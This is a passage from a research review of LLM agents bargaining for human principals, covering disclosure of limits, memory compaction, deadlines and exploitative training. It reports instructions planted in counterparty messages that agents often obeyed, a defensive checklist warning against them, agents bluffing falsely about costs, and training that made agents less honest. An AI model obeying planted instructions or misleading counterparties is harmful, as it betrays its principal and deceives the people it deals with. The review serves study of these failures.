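Liu tried three ways of protecting the principal, all on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The first was a checklist of duties for the agent to work through privately before each action. The second was a set of instructions from PrincipalBench, a benchmark by Bojie Li and Noah Shi (2026) that tests whether agents stay loyal to their principals under social pressure from an LLM counterparty. The third was a program that blocked binding actions outside the agent's authority.

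| Protection | Disclosed something private | Deals | Average surplus | Right outcome with no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 59% | 0.13 | 30% |
| Checklist | 49% | 55% | 0.10 | 30% |
| PrincipalBench instructions | 35% | 26% | 0.04 | 23% |
| Program that blocks actions | 57% | 54% | 0.16 | 33% |

The PrincipalBench instructions protected secrets best, but they cut the number of deals by more than half. Their wording suggests why. They describe the counterparty as an adversarial stranger, recommend short refusals without reasons, and forbid the agent to name or accept an amount exactly at its limit. The last rule makes the limit harder to guess, but it also makes the agent turn down deals that the principal would have accepted. Ethan, for example, would rather pay $3,600 than the full bill. Liu, Li and Shi found a similar trade-off in which changes that made models leak less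 also made them refuse too often.

The checklist had one clear benefit. It included a warning to distrust instructions inside the counterparty's messages, and the rate at which the model obeyed such planted instructions fell from 57% to 20%. That drop is much larger than the variation of about 11 points that Liu found when repeating the unprotected runs.

The blocking program stopped every deal worse than the limit and nearly all unauthorised ones, but it lowered the deal rate by 5 points. It did not improve secrecy because it did not check the messages. Liu concludes that confidentiality would need a filter on what the agent writes. A simple filter could use Liu's scoring test and send back any message that mentions the limit beside words such as "lowest" or "can't go above", but the agent might then reveal the same information in a paraphrase.

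Another option is to leave the $3,600 out of Ethan's instructions and give the agent only $2,650, the amount it may accept without asking. An agent that doesn't know the $3,600 can't reveal it. Revealing $2,650 is far less damaging, although agents did so in up to 20% of episodes and the counterparty took advantage of it too. But the agent would have to ask Ethan about every offer above $2,650, which takes a turn each time and requires Ethan to be available.

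### When the limits are no secret

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, studied how LLM agents bargain once the limits are known. They tested ten models, ranging from GPT-5 mini to GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, all with little reasoning. Two copies of a model bargained over one item, and there was always a price that suited both. The prompt supplied the information, so neither agent had to disclose anything or decide whether to believe the other. In one version, each agent knew its own limit and that a deal could benefit both, while in the full-information version each knew both limits.

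The negotiation lasted two, four or six messages. The last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that spoke first also made the last offer. The researchers scored each deal as four times the buyer's share of the surplus multiplied by the seller's share, and scored no deal as 0. A bicycle price of $130 scores 1, $145 scores 0.75 and $155 scores about 0.31.

With six messages, full information raised the average score for seven of the ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, which went from 0.71 to 0.83. It lowered the score for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7, with Grok's falling from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok's pairs agreed more often with full information, in 100% of negotiations instead of 80%, but the deals became extremely one-sided. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern with four messages, where its deal rate rose from 70% to 93%.

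A principal cares more about its own share than about an even split, and its share depended heavily on who went first. The table shows the seller's share of the surplus in completed deals.

| Model, messages and information | Seller goes first | Buyer goes first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages, less information | 68.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.1, two messages, both limits known | 97.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six messages, both limits known | 74.5% | 32.6% |
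| Grok 4.7, six messages, both limits known | 98.7% | 17.4% |

With only two messages, the negotiation is an ultimatum game, in which one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 came close to the theoretical prediction that the proposer takes nearly all the gains, which people don't follow. For the bicycle, a seller's share of 97.3% means a price of about 158 dollars, and a share of 0.4% means just over 100 dollars. Private limits had protected the responding side, because a proposer who doesn't know the other side's limit risks losing the deal by asking for too much.

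Backward induction predicts the same result with six messages as with two, since the same side still makes the last offer. Grok 4.7's sellers came close to that result when they went first, but GPT-5.1 and most of the others moved towards an even split. For instance, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. More time to make counteroffers seems to have protected these agents from some of the consequences of a known limit.

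Erdogan and colleagues also told only one side both limits. With two messages and the seller going first, an informed seller earned more than in the version with less information in all ten models. When the buyer went first, the same knowledge left the seller's earnings the same or lower in nine of the ten. This is expected because a seller who can only accept or reject cannot use the buyer's limit. Disclosing a limit is most dangerous when the other side will make the last offer and little time is left to reply.

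GPT-5.1 also bargained harder at the deadline when it knew both limits. In six-message negotiations against a copy of itself, 17 of 30 reached a final offer on the fifth message, compared with 5 of 30 in the version with less information. In 13 of those 17, the agent asked for more than in its previous offer. Against other models, GPT-5.1 raised its demand in 53 of 70 final offers with full information and 19 of 49 with less. These agents kept the chance to make the last offer and often used it to ask for more, much like the proposers in the reverse ultimatum game. The comparison between information conditions is imperfect because the information also affected which negotiations were still open by then.

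Full information helped most when the surplus was small. Four of the models also bargained against each other in all six possible pairs. Every pair scored higher with both limits known when the limits were at most 15 dollars apart, but the three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored lower when the gap was above 35 dollars. The benefit at small gaps is consistent with the problem of private limits, since two agents with only 5 dollars between their limits can easily miss a deal by bluffing, and a buyer with a limit of 105 dollars has little to lose by revealing it to a seller with a limit of 100.

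An agent that states its limit in conversation also has to persuade the other side that the limit is real. In one negotiation, GPT-5.1 was buying with a limit of 26.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 was selling with a limit of 22.4. The seller claimed that an offer of 25 was below its cost, although its private reasoning correctly put the profit at 2.6. The buyer took the claim into account and raised its offer to 26. The seller rejected that offer, again saying it was below cost, and both got nothing. If agents bluff like this, an honest statement of a limit may not save a deal even when it should.

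### Early or late

The best time to disclose something depends on what it is. A deadline is most useful to disclose early, while the other side can still change its pace. In the earlier example, the buyer has to leave after round 5 and both sides concede steadily. If the buyer reveals the deadline at the start, the price is about 133 dollars. If the buyer waits until after round 3, the seller has already asked for 170 dollars and has two rounds left to come down. The price is then about 141 dollars if the seller spreads its remaining concessions evenly over those rounds. If the buyer never mentions the deadline, the price is about 154 dollars.

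A limit, by contrast, is less costly to disclose late. Suppose a buyer with all ten rounds and a limit of 160 dollars would normally pay about 133. If the buyer mentions the limit in the first round, the seller can hold out for nearly all of it, which could cost the buyer up to 27 dollars. By round 6 the seller has come down to 140, so disclosure can cost the buyer only about 7 dollars unless the seller withdraws that offer. Liu's counterparty goes to the stated limit whenever it detects one, which makes late disclosure look more expensive than it would be with a seller who stands by earlier offers.

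It is harder to say when LLM agents reveal their limit. Liu reports whether an agent stated its limit at any point in up to ten turns, but not in which turn, and the added sentence in the paired runs always came in the first message. A rate of 40% could come from agents that open with their limit or from agents that reveal it under pressure near the end. A filter on the first few messages might be enough for the first kind, while the second would need protection until the deal closes. Liu plans to release the logs of every episode, and counting stated limits by turn would show when these 17 models reveal theirs.

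## Bargaining without a record of earlier rounds

An LLM agent relies on the stored record of a negotiation, so cutting part of that record may remove the agent's deadline, its opening offer or any sign that it has already revealed a secret. Researchers have cut agents' memory in several experiments, but apparently not yet in price negotiations.

### Why software cuts the record

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. In the negotiations that Bergemann and colleagues used for training, the instructions took up about 2,500 tokens and each round added about 1,100. The cap was 13,312 tokens, which a typical negotiation would slightly exceed in its tenth round. When a negotiation ran over the cap, the software ended it without a deal. This happened in about 3.2% of negotiations at the start of training, and less often later, as the negotiations got shorter. Removing the oldest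 messages would have let those negotiations continue, but the agent would no longer have been able to see what those messages said.

Several leading models of 2026 can read about a million tokens at once, enough for roughly 900 such rounds, so haggling over a bicycle would never fill the space. Developers still have reasons to cut the record. Models become less accurate as the text gets longer, even if it contains everything they need, and *Slipstream* (2026) cites drops of 14% to 85%. The same record may also include the agent's listing searches, email and negotiations with other sellers. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that some systems cut when the space is nearly full and others at fixed intervals, whatever the agent is doing. A cut at a fixed interval could come in the middle of an exchange of offers.

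The simplest method keeps only the last few messages. Most agent software instead has a model summarise the work so far and then continues from the summary, which developers call compaction. Programs differ in what they keep besides the summary. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task instructions and the latest exchange, while OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, keeps the system prompt by default. OpenCode would therefore keep a limit of 160 dollars stated in the system prompt, but would lose one stated in the principal's first message unless the summary repeated it.

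### What a forgetful buyer would do

Suppose the agent buying the bicycle can read only its system prompt and the last four messages, two from each side. The predictions here are inferences from how agents use the record, and no experiment has confirmed them.

If the software has removed an early message that gave the deadline, the buyer can't tell whether it is in round 3 or round 9. It will hold out too long and lose the deal if it assumes there is plenty of time, or give in too soon if it assumes the end is near. It also can't warn the seller about the deadline, although such a warning often helps. The agents in the hiring negotiations with a deadline stated once were less affected because they could still read the notice.

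A buyer that loses the record of its opening offer could accidentally bargain harder. Suppose it opens at 80 dollars, concedes steadily and bids 120 in round 5. If it then mistakes 120 for its opening offer in a new ten-round negotiation, it will raise its bid by 4 dollars a round instead of 8. Against a seller who comes down steadily from 200 to 100, it will pay about 129 dollars instead of 133. But its bid will reach only 140 by round 10 of the actual negotiation, so it will lose a deal with a seller who won't go below 145. Losing the opening offer wouldn't affect a buyer that concedes half of its remaining room each round, because it needs only its last bid.

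The seller's opening offer disappears from the record too. According to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the final terms between LLM agents depended heavily on the opening offers. An extreme first price should therefore have less influence once it is gone, and the oldest price still visible should have more.

The buyer would also find it harder to judge how much further the seller might lower its price. Estimating a limit from shrinking concessions takes at least three offers, and the last four messages contain only two of the seller's. The buyer can see the size of the latest concession but not whether concessions are shrinking, so it may keep pressing for a lower price after the seller has reached its limit. A seller with the full record can still estimate the buyer's limit this way.

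A buyer with no record of its refusals may accept a worse offer than one it has already turned down. Suppose it refuses $135, the seller goes back up to $150, and several messages later the seller offers $145. A buyer that sees only the latest messages would treat this as a $5 concession, even though it is $10 worse than the offer it refused. Fershtman and Seidmann explain late deals by assuming that negotiators won't accept worse terms than they have refused. That explanation would no longer apply here, so an agent without the record should settle earlier and on worse terms.

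Forgetting earlier rounds makes disclosure more likely and harder to manage. A seller can ask for the buyer's limit repeatedly, and the buyer won't know that it has already declined. If the buyer reveals its limit one time in ten, the seller has a 41% chance of learning it within five independent attempts. A buyer that has already revealed its limit of 160 may later claim that its maximum is 130, which the seller knows is false. The seller can also make false claims about earlier rounds, such as that the buyer agreed to 150, and the buyer can't check them.

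### What summaries leave out

A good summary would prevent many of these losses, but models often leave out the instructions that a bargaining agent most needs. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied coding agents that had to rebuild a program without copying it, using the internet or basing their version on the original. The agents read these three rules once, at the start. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints. The tenth left out about two, because each summary drew on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

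In 44 coding sessions with real users, the same researchers found that summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. "Buy the bicycle" resembles an instruction about what to build, while "Don't go above 160" and "don't say I need it tonight" are more like the instructions summaries often lose. A lost rule doesn't always lead to a breach, and forgetting the rules can't have started the cheating in the program-rebuilding tasks, because it began before the first summary.

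Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent reading a summary can't tell a plan it wrote itself from an established fact. A buyer that had planned to settle at 145 might later treat 145 as the agreed price.

The problem persists with newer models. In the *CompAct-Bench* test (November 2026), models compressed the record of a half-finished task to a tenth of its length. An agent that had reliably completed these tasks with the full record succeeded in only 46% to 68.5% of cases with the compressed one, depending on which model had compressed it.

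### Resetting one agent between rounds

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) reports the experiment closest to bargaining. Two agents shared a limited supply of three resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each had private projects that required particular combinations of resources and earned points when completed. In each of four rounds, both agents could send up to five messages before deciding separately what to buy. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing for that round.

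In half the games, both agents remembered all earlier rounds. In the other half, the software erased one agent's memory after every round. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which two copies of a model reached the highest possible joint score, first with full memory and then with resets.

| Model | Goals conflict strongly | Goals conflict mildly | Goals compatible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
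| GPT-5 mini | 43 → 35 | 69 → 64 | 90 → 84 | 67 → 61 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 40 → 25 | 54 → 34 | 38 → 50 | 44 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 → 30 | 48 → 59 | 81 → 78 | 51 → 56 |

Resets lowered the average by 6.3 points for GPT-5 mini and 7.7 for Qwen3.5 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better with them. Yao and colleagues suggest that resets did not hurt Claude because it usually kept talking until it ran out of messages, while the other two often decided early.

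Qwen3.5 Flash also did better with resets when the two agents' goals were compatible. With full memory, its pairs often settled on a poor split in an early round and kept it. They repeated such a split in 31 of the 51 rounds where they could have improved on it, compared with 5 of 24 with resets. Erasing one agent's memory apparently forced the pair to discuss the split again.

These differences are uncertain. Each percentage for a given level of conflict comes from 80 rounds, and each average from 240. Even if all the rounds were independent, chance could easily move the difference between two averages by up to 9 points, which is more than any of the three changes. But there is no history in the first round, so the effect on later rounds may be larger than the changes in the averages.

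When one agent's memory was due to be erased, the researchers also told the other agent in its prompt that it would face a different opponent each round. This gave that agent less reason to rely on earlier arrangements, whereas a seller facing a forgetful buyer would normally know that the buyer was the same. The resets came between complete negotiations, so an agent lost its record of earlier rounds but could still read everything said in the current one, including its opening bid.

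An agent that has the record may still not use it. Yao and colleagues describe agents that proposed a split, got the other side to agree, and then worked out a different purchase from scratch. The agents' private reasoning did not mention their own proposal.

### When a longer memory does harm

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied memory length more systematically, though in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with access to between 0 and 80 earlier rounds. More memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, gpt-oss-20b cooperated 92% of the time with two earlier rounds in memory and 21% with 80. Agents with no memory often did not cooperate at all, and many models did best with five rounds or fewer.

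The researchers then replaced the visible history with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation largely recovered, so the harm came mainly from what the record contained. A long record keeps old retaliation in view. By analogy, a bargaining agent that reads ten refusals in a row might become more stubborn, and cutting the record might make it concede sooner, which could save a deal or give away surplus.

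The effect of memory differs in other games. *DPBench* (2026) found no clear change in how often Gemini 2.5 Flash agents blocked each other from shared resources when they could see the last three or five steps, but it ran only 20 trials per condition. The results don't support a general rule that agents do better with more memory or with less.

### A limit that changes midway

A principal may change the limit during a negotiation. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, Liu's test of agents bargaining for a principal, the principal tightened the limit at the third turn in 30% of the situations. Suppose Ethan tells his agent to pay no more than $3,600 of his hospital bill, then lowers the limit to $3,200. If the agent settles at $3,400, it has obeyed only the old instruction. Liu calls this a stale-mandate breach.

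Across the 17 models, 13% of the deals made after a limit changed met the old limit but not the current one. Including deals that broke both, 15% broke the current limit. The rates for individual models imply that about 8% of all deals in the benchmark broke the limit in force. Changing the limit therefore seems to make breaches more common, although the pooled figures don't show which models account for the increase.

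Liu does not mention earlier messages being removed, and the negotiations lasted at most ten turns, so these agents probably overlooked an instruction they could still read. Truncating memory could make the problem worse. Software that always keeps the original instructions but removes later messages would preserve the $3,600 limit and might delete the $3,200 one. The agent would then have a clear but outdated limit. Developers can avoid this by replacing the number in the original instructions whenever the principal changes it.

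### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied how much of the record an LLM agent can read while it bargains over a price. It is therefore unknown whether truncating the record changes when agents reveal their limits, or how much surplus a counterparty can gain because an agent cannot read earlier rounds.

An experiment could use the bicycle sale, with ten offers per side. The buyer's agent would see the last two, four or eight messages, or all of them, while the seller's agent would see the full record and not know about the cuts. The researchers would then swap the roles. About 300 negotiations per condition would usually be enough to detect a fall in the deal rate from 80% to 70%.

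To find out which loss matters, the researchers would restore one item at a time, such as the number of rounds left, both opening offers, the full list of prices, or a note of what the agent had refused and revealed. If restoring only the number of rounds left returned concessions to their usual timing, the missing deadline would be the likely cause of the change. They could also replace the removed messages with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of a shorter prompt.

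Another version would let the agent keep private notes. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), where pairs of agents had to develop a shared code, agents that could see their notes and the last ten rounds reached 94% accuracy. Agents without notes reached between 34% and 52%, even when they could see up to 40 rounds, though this comparison used a single random seed. A bargaining agent might not need to write down the formal offers itself, because the software already has them and could list them all in a few lines. Disclosures are harder to track because they are made in ordinary sentences.

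The experiment would need two sellers. An ordinary seller would bargain as usual, while an exploitative one would ask for the buyer's limit every few turns, return to prices worse than those the buyer had refused, and sometimes claim an agreement that never happened. The cost of truncation would be the extra surplus that the exploitative seller gained from a buyer with a truncated record, compared with one that had the full record. The researchers should also record the turn in which the buyer first stated its limit. Part of the scoring already exists, because Bergemann and colleagues' training software checks whether an agent accepts a worse offer than one it has refused.

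## Who gains when time runs short

A buyer in a hurry may pay more because they raise their bids faster. They may pay even more if the seller notices the hurry and holds out for a better price. The seller has exploited the hurry only in the second case, and the final price alone can't show whether that happened. Some researchers have therefore replaced one of the two bargainers with a program, so they know exactly how hurried it is and how it reacts to each offer.

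### A counterparty in a hurry

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLMs, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model negotiated a price 1,800 times, half as the buyer and half as the seller. The counterparty was a program with a price limit, a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) and an urgency between 0 and 1, all hidden from the model. GPT-5.2 put the program's moves into words but couldn't change them.

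On each turn, the program gives up a fraction of the distance between its last price and its limit. Leaving aside its stance, random noise and its reaction to the agent, that fraction is

0.12 + 0.28 × urgency

Suppose the program is selling the bicycle with a limit of 100 dollars and has asked for 200. If it is not hurried at all, it gives up 12% of the 100-dollar gap and asks for 188. If it is fully hurried, it gives up 40% and asks for 160. After two more offers, the unhurried seller is at 168 and the hurried one at about 122. A hurried program also opens closer to its limit. When an offer is within that limit, full urgency makes the odds of acceptance about 2.7 times higher.

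The agent can lose this advantage by conceding fast, because the program then concedes less. The effect is strongest in the harshest of the program's six versions. In that version, an aggressive seller under full time pressure lowers its price from 200 to 170 if the buyer hasn't changed its bid, but only to 196 if the buyer has been raising its bid by a tenth of the permitted price range each round.

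A third of the negotiations had no surplus. Another third had a surplus and a counterparty with ordinary urgency, and in the rest the counterparty was more hurried on average. The table shows the average percentage of the surplus that some of the agents got, counting failed negotiations as zero. The agents in the last three rows are simple programs that give up a fixed share of their remaining room with each offer, whatever the other side does.

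| Agent | Ordinary counterparty | Hurried counterparty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.0 | 73.8 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57.7 | 63.0 | +5.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.8 | 70.3 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4 | 67.6 | +3.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.8 | 61.3 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.2 | 54.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8 | 19.1 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9 | 63.8 | −0.1 |
| Program conceding 1% | 25.6 | 29.0 | +3.4 |
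| Program conceding 10% | 28.3 | 29.7 | +1.4 |
| Program conceding 30% | 38.3 | 39.1 | +0.7 |

The published results allow this comparison for 11 of the 13 LLMs, which gained about 3 points on average from a hurried counterparty. The three simple programs gained about 2, although they can't detect hurry. So most of the LLMs' gain probably came from the counterparty conceding faster on its own. The change for a single model could also vary by about 3 points by chance.

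Claude Opus 4.6, which gained nearly 9 points, is the model most likely to have pressed its advantage, but part of that gain may reflect how it usually bargains. Among the simple programs, those slower to concede gained more from a hurried counterparty, and Zhang and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 as one of the models that open high and then hold. Comparing its concessions to hurried and unhurried counterparties would show whether it conceded more slowly when the other side was giving way.

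Round limits themselves caused almost no failures. In the ten LLMs with a published breakdown, at most 0.1% of negotiations ran out of rounds.

### An agent in a hurry

Zhang and colleagues also reversed the imbalance for three models, putting the agent under more time pressure than the counterparty. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus fell from 73.8% to 68.9%, Grok 4.20's fell from 61.4% to 59.5%, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 19%. Deal rates hardly changed.

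When they were in a hurry, the two stronger models did at least as well as they had against an ordinary counterparty, where they got 65.0% and 58.8%. Their apparent loss came mainly from no longer facing someone in a rush. The counterparty could hardly have exploited their urgency anyway, because its rule has no term for it and reacts only to offers. Urgency also changes nobody's payoff in this test, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it.

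A real deadline puts more pressure on negotiators when missing it means losing the deal. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, simulated a freight broker who hires trucking firms, known as carriers, and has ten rounds to agree a rate for each load. One type of carrier tries to use the deadline by holding back its concessions. The scripted version has given up only 17% of the total it can concede by round 7, 33% by round 8 and 59% by round 9, and would give up the rest in round 10. The researchers also had an LLM, gpt-oss-20b, play this type of carrier. The broker followed a formula in both cases.

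| Deadline-driven carrier | Deals | Broker's share of the price range, deals only | Carrier's share, deals only | Carrier's share, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 100% | 66% | 34% | 34% |
| Played by an LLM | 71.6% | 59% | 41% | 29% |

In this case, waiting for the deadline hurt both sides. The LLM got better rates than the script when it made a deal, but it lost more than a quarter of its deals and ended up with less on average. The broker lost even more, with its average falling from 66% to 42% of the range.

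This was not entirely due to the model's judgement. Its prompt limited late concessions to 12% of the price range per round, while the script could make a much larger concession at the end. The script's formula also forced it to settle at the deadline. A carrier following the LLM's instructions could run out of rounds while still willing to lower its price further.

In a separate comparison, gpt-oss-20b played the broker against scripted carriers. Its prompt told it to concede more aggressively as the deadline approached and, in the last two or three rounds, to be willing to accept any rate up to its target. It made deals in 69.6% of negotiations, compared with 64.4% for the formula, a difference that could be due to chance. In those deals it kept 64% of the price range, compared with 69% for the formula. Counting failures as zero, both brokers averaged about 44% or 45%, so the LLM broker's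 extra deals roughly offset the higher prices it paid. The comparison didn't include an LLM broker without the deadline advice, so it can't show how much that advice affected the results.

### Words about time

A counterparty can also claim to be in a hurry or try to rush the agent. Two experiments measured the effect of such language while prices stayed the same.

In TERMS-Bench, some versions of the counterparty wrote messages that reflected their stance, while others with the same pricing rules always wrote neutral ones. All 13 models got less of the surplus when the messages were informative, even though extra information should help or at least do no harm. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5, or about 4 dollars on the bicycle. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and that pressing ones also made them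 bargain worse.

The pressing messages used the language of urgency and deadlines, but they revealed little about whether the counterparty was hurried. The program chose its tone from its stance, its latest concession and the round. A hurried program makes larger concessions, which make a pressing message less likely. Under the published settings, with 80% of the rounds gone, an aggressive counterparty sounds pressing about 71% of the time if it is not hurried and 61% if it is fully hurried. For a neutral one the figures are 28% and 19%. An agent that took talk of deadlines as a sign of weakness would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right. People may behave differently, and an honest announcement of a final deadline can help both sides, but the offers are a better guide than tone.

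The researchers repeated the test with real products, each with a public reference price that the agents could rely on. The loss from informative messages shrank for all 11 models they tested.

Liu tested the effect of a false deadline in SovereignNegotiation-Bench. In one version of each situation, the counterparty said that its offer was about to expire, although the offer in fact kept improving. Its concessions were otherwise identical to those of a cooperative counterparty. Across 17 open-weight models, agents reached the right outcome without breaching their principal's instructions in 37% of negotiations with the false deadline and 38% without it, a difference well within chance. Gemma-4-31B had the largest drop, from 81% to 76%, and some models did slightly better with the false deadline. Instructions planted in the counterparty's messages lowered the average much more, by 12 points.

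This is reassuring evidence of obedience, but it provides little evidence about price. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer still counts as a success if the offer is within its mandate. Because the offers kept improving, accepting early would have cost the principal money, but the published comparison of tactics doesn't include the surplus. The losses in TERMS-Bench show that language can make an agent accept worse terms without making it break a rule. Reporting the surplus with and without the false deadline would show whether that happened here, and the episode logs should contain the necessary prices.

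The freight broker's formula avoids the problem because it doesn't take the carrier's messages as input, and an LLM only puts the formula's decisions into sentences. But brokers revise their target rates during negotiations, so the formula has to adjust. Suppose a bicycle buyer is moving steadily from 80 towards 160 dollars. After it offers 120 in round 5, its principal lowers the target to 130. Recalculating from the start would give an offer of 110 in round 6, which the seller might take as bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues find the point on the new schedule where the offer would be 120 and continue from there, so the buyer offers 120, 125 and then 130. Their formula never withdrew an offer, whereas the LLM broker lowered a previous offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average.

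The drawback of this protection is that the formula can't respond to true statements either. Even if a carrier really has another load to collect in five minutes, the broker's next offer will be the same as it would have been otherwise.

### Knowing more and getting less

An agent can exploit a hurried counterparty only if it recognises the hurry and then acts on it. Zhang and colleagues could examine these steps separately because they asked each agent in every round what it believed about the other side's limit, urgency and stance.

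For every leading model, the average error in its beliefs stayed the same or grew over ten rounds, although each new offer contained more evidence. The agents were worst at judging stance. The ten models with published figures identified it correctly between 39% and 46% of the time. Always answering "aggressive" would have been right about 41% of the time, given how often each stance occurred.

Models with more accurate beliefs also didn't necessarily get better deals. Of those ten models, GPT-4o-mini estimated urgency most accurately but was by far the worst bargainer. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs overall but got only a middling share of the surplus.

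The researchers then gave the agents the missing information, and the stronger models used plain facts much better than probabilities. The researchers measured how far each version closed the gap between an agent and a calculated policy that plays nearly optimally against this program. In one version, the agent received the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to each limit, urgency and stance, given the offers so far. This closed 18% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 and only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. In another version, the agent was told the true limit, urgency and stance. This closed about 70% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and all of it for Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.7, but almost none for GPT-4o-mini.

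This seems to contradict the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues described earlier, in which agents that knew the other's limit ended up with less. Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.7.

The difference in opponents probably matters. The program in TERMS-Bench moves towards its limit by rule, so an agent that knows the limit can wait for the program to reach it. The opponent in the other experiment was a copy of the same model, which could open high and hold firm. Zhang and colleagues also used the highest available reasoning level, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran the Claude models without extended reasoning to save money. Nobody has varied one of these factors while keeping the other fixed.

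Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain their result by anchoring, the pull that a first number has on later ones. An agent that knows only the range of the other side's possible limits tends to aim for the far end of that range. In one sale of a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller with a limit of $1.32 planned to open near the top of the buyer's possible range and concede slowly. It asked for $3.20, above the buyer's limit of $2.64, and they settled at $2.30, which gave the seller about three-quarters of the surplus. Neither side knew the other's limit in that example, but the same opening works even better against an agent that does know the other's limit and moves toward the opening price.

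The informed agents did try to use what they knew. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone, and they averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. By its ratings, the uninformed agents were slightly too trusting. Yet the misleading claims didn't win the informed side a better price. In theory, an informed party can also use its advantage by delaying, but the informed agents didn't do this. Giving one side the other's limit changed the average length of the negotiations by less than half a round for every model.

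The rules may have contributed. Both sides named their prices at the same time and traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, so knowing the seller's limit was much less useful to the buyer than knowing what the seller would ask. Suppose the bicycle's buyer knows that the seller would accept 100 dollars, and only one round is left. If the buyer could make the last offer, it would name 101, and the seller would have little reason to refuse. With simultaneous prices, the seller has to set its price without seeing the buyer's. If the seller asks for 125 and the buyer bids 101, both get nothing. To be sure of a deal, the buyer has to bid at least what it expects the seller to ask, and a bid of 130 against that ask of 125 would give a price of 127.50.

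This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers say their trial runs with alternating offers gave similar results. But those runs were preliminary, and the researchers published no figures from them. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message negotiations, informed sellers who went first earned more in all ten models. This suggests that knowledge does help when an agent can make one final offer that the other side must accept or refuse.

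The harm from leaking a limit or deadline therefore depends on the counterparty. Liu's scripted counterparty moves straight to a stated limit and stays there, which is why one sentence revealing the limit wiped out the whole surplus in that test. An untrained LLM may gain nothing from the same information. The principal usually can't tell which kind of counterparty it will face, and a firm could switch from one to the other overnight.

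### Training an agent to take more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested how easily a model that is poor at exploiting its opponent can be trained to do it well. They trained Qwen3-8B with two reinforcement learning methods. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. During training, the model knew its opponent's limit, but the opponent, an untrained copy of the model, didn't know the model's limit.

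As a buyer, the trained model lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus with either method, which would be 27 dollars for the bicycle. As a seller, it raised the price by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with the other. The harsher of these two sellers charged slightly more than the buyer's limit on average, so the untrained buyer went from gaining 63% of the surplus to losing 3%.

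Extracting the highest price wasn't the most profitable policy, even against a weak opponent, because the harsher seller also lost more deals. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the milder seller. With failed deals counted as zero profit, the harsher seller's profit rose by 18% of the surplus, while the milder seller's rose by 31%.

The opponent's weakness matters to these results. A buyer that pays more than its own limit has failed at the simplest part of the task, which stronger models rarely do. Training against an opponent that kept to its limit would show how much of the gain comes from using private knowledge and how much from exploiting an opponent that accepts almost any offer.

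Training also lowered the model's honesty ratings, though the reward did not include honesty. But the messages were often bland. In one sale of salt between two copies that had trained together, the seller wrote that it wanted a price that benefited both parties and asked for $7.00. An untrained seller in the same situation had asked for $5.50. The buyer paid $6.50, above its limit of $6.17. A filter that looks for threats or lies in the messages would miss this pressure, which came from the asking price.

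When both sides learned together, the results favoured the seller and more negotiations failed. With one method, when only the buyer knew the seller's limit, the two sides together realised 83% of the available surplus, down from 90% before training.

### The side that can refuse

If an agent can learn to press harder, its counterparty can also learn to resist. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) measured which side affects the outcome more in a simpler setting. One LLM had 100 dollars and instructions to keep as much as possible. The other had up to ten messages to persuade it to give some away. It could appeal to urgency, emotion or logic but could not threaten or deceive. Fifteen models played 1,049 of these games, each meeting every other in both roles.

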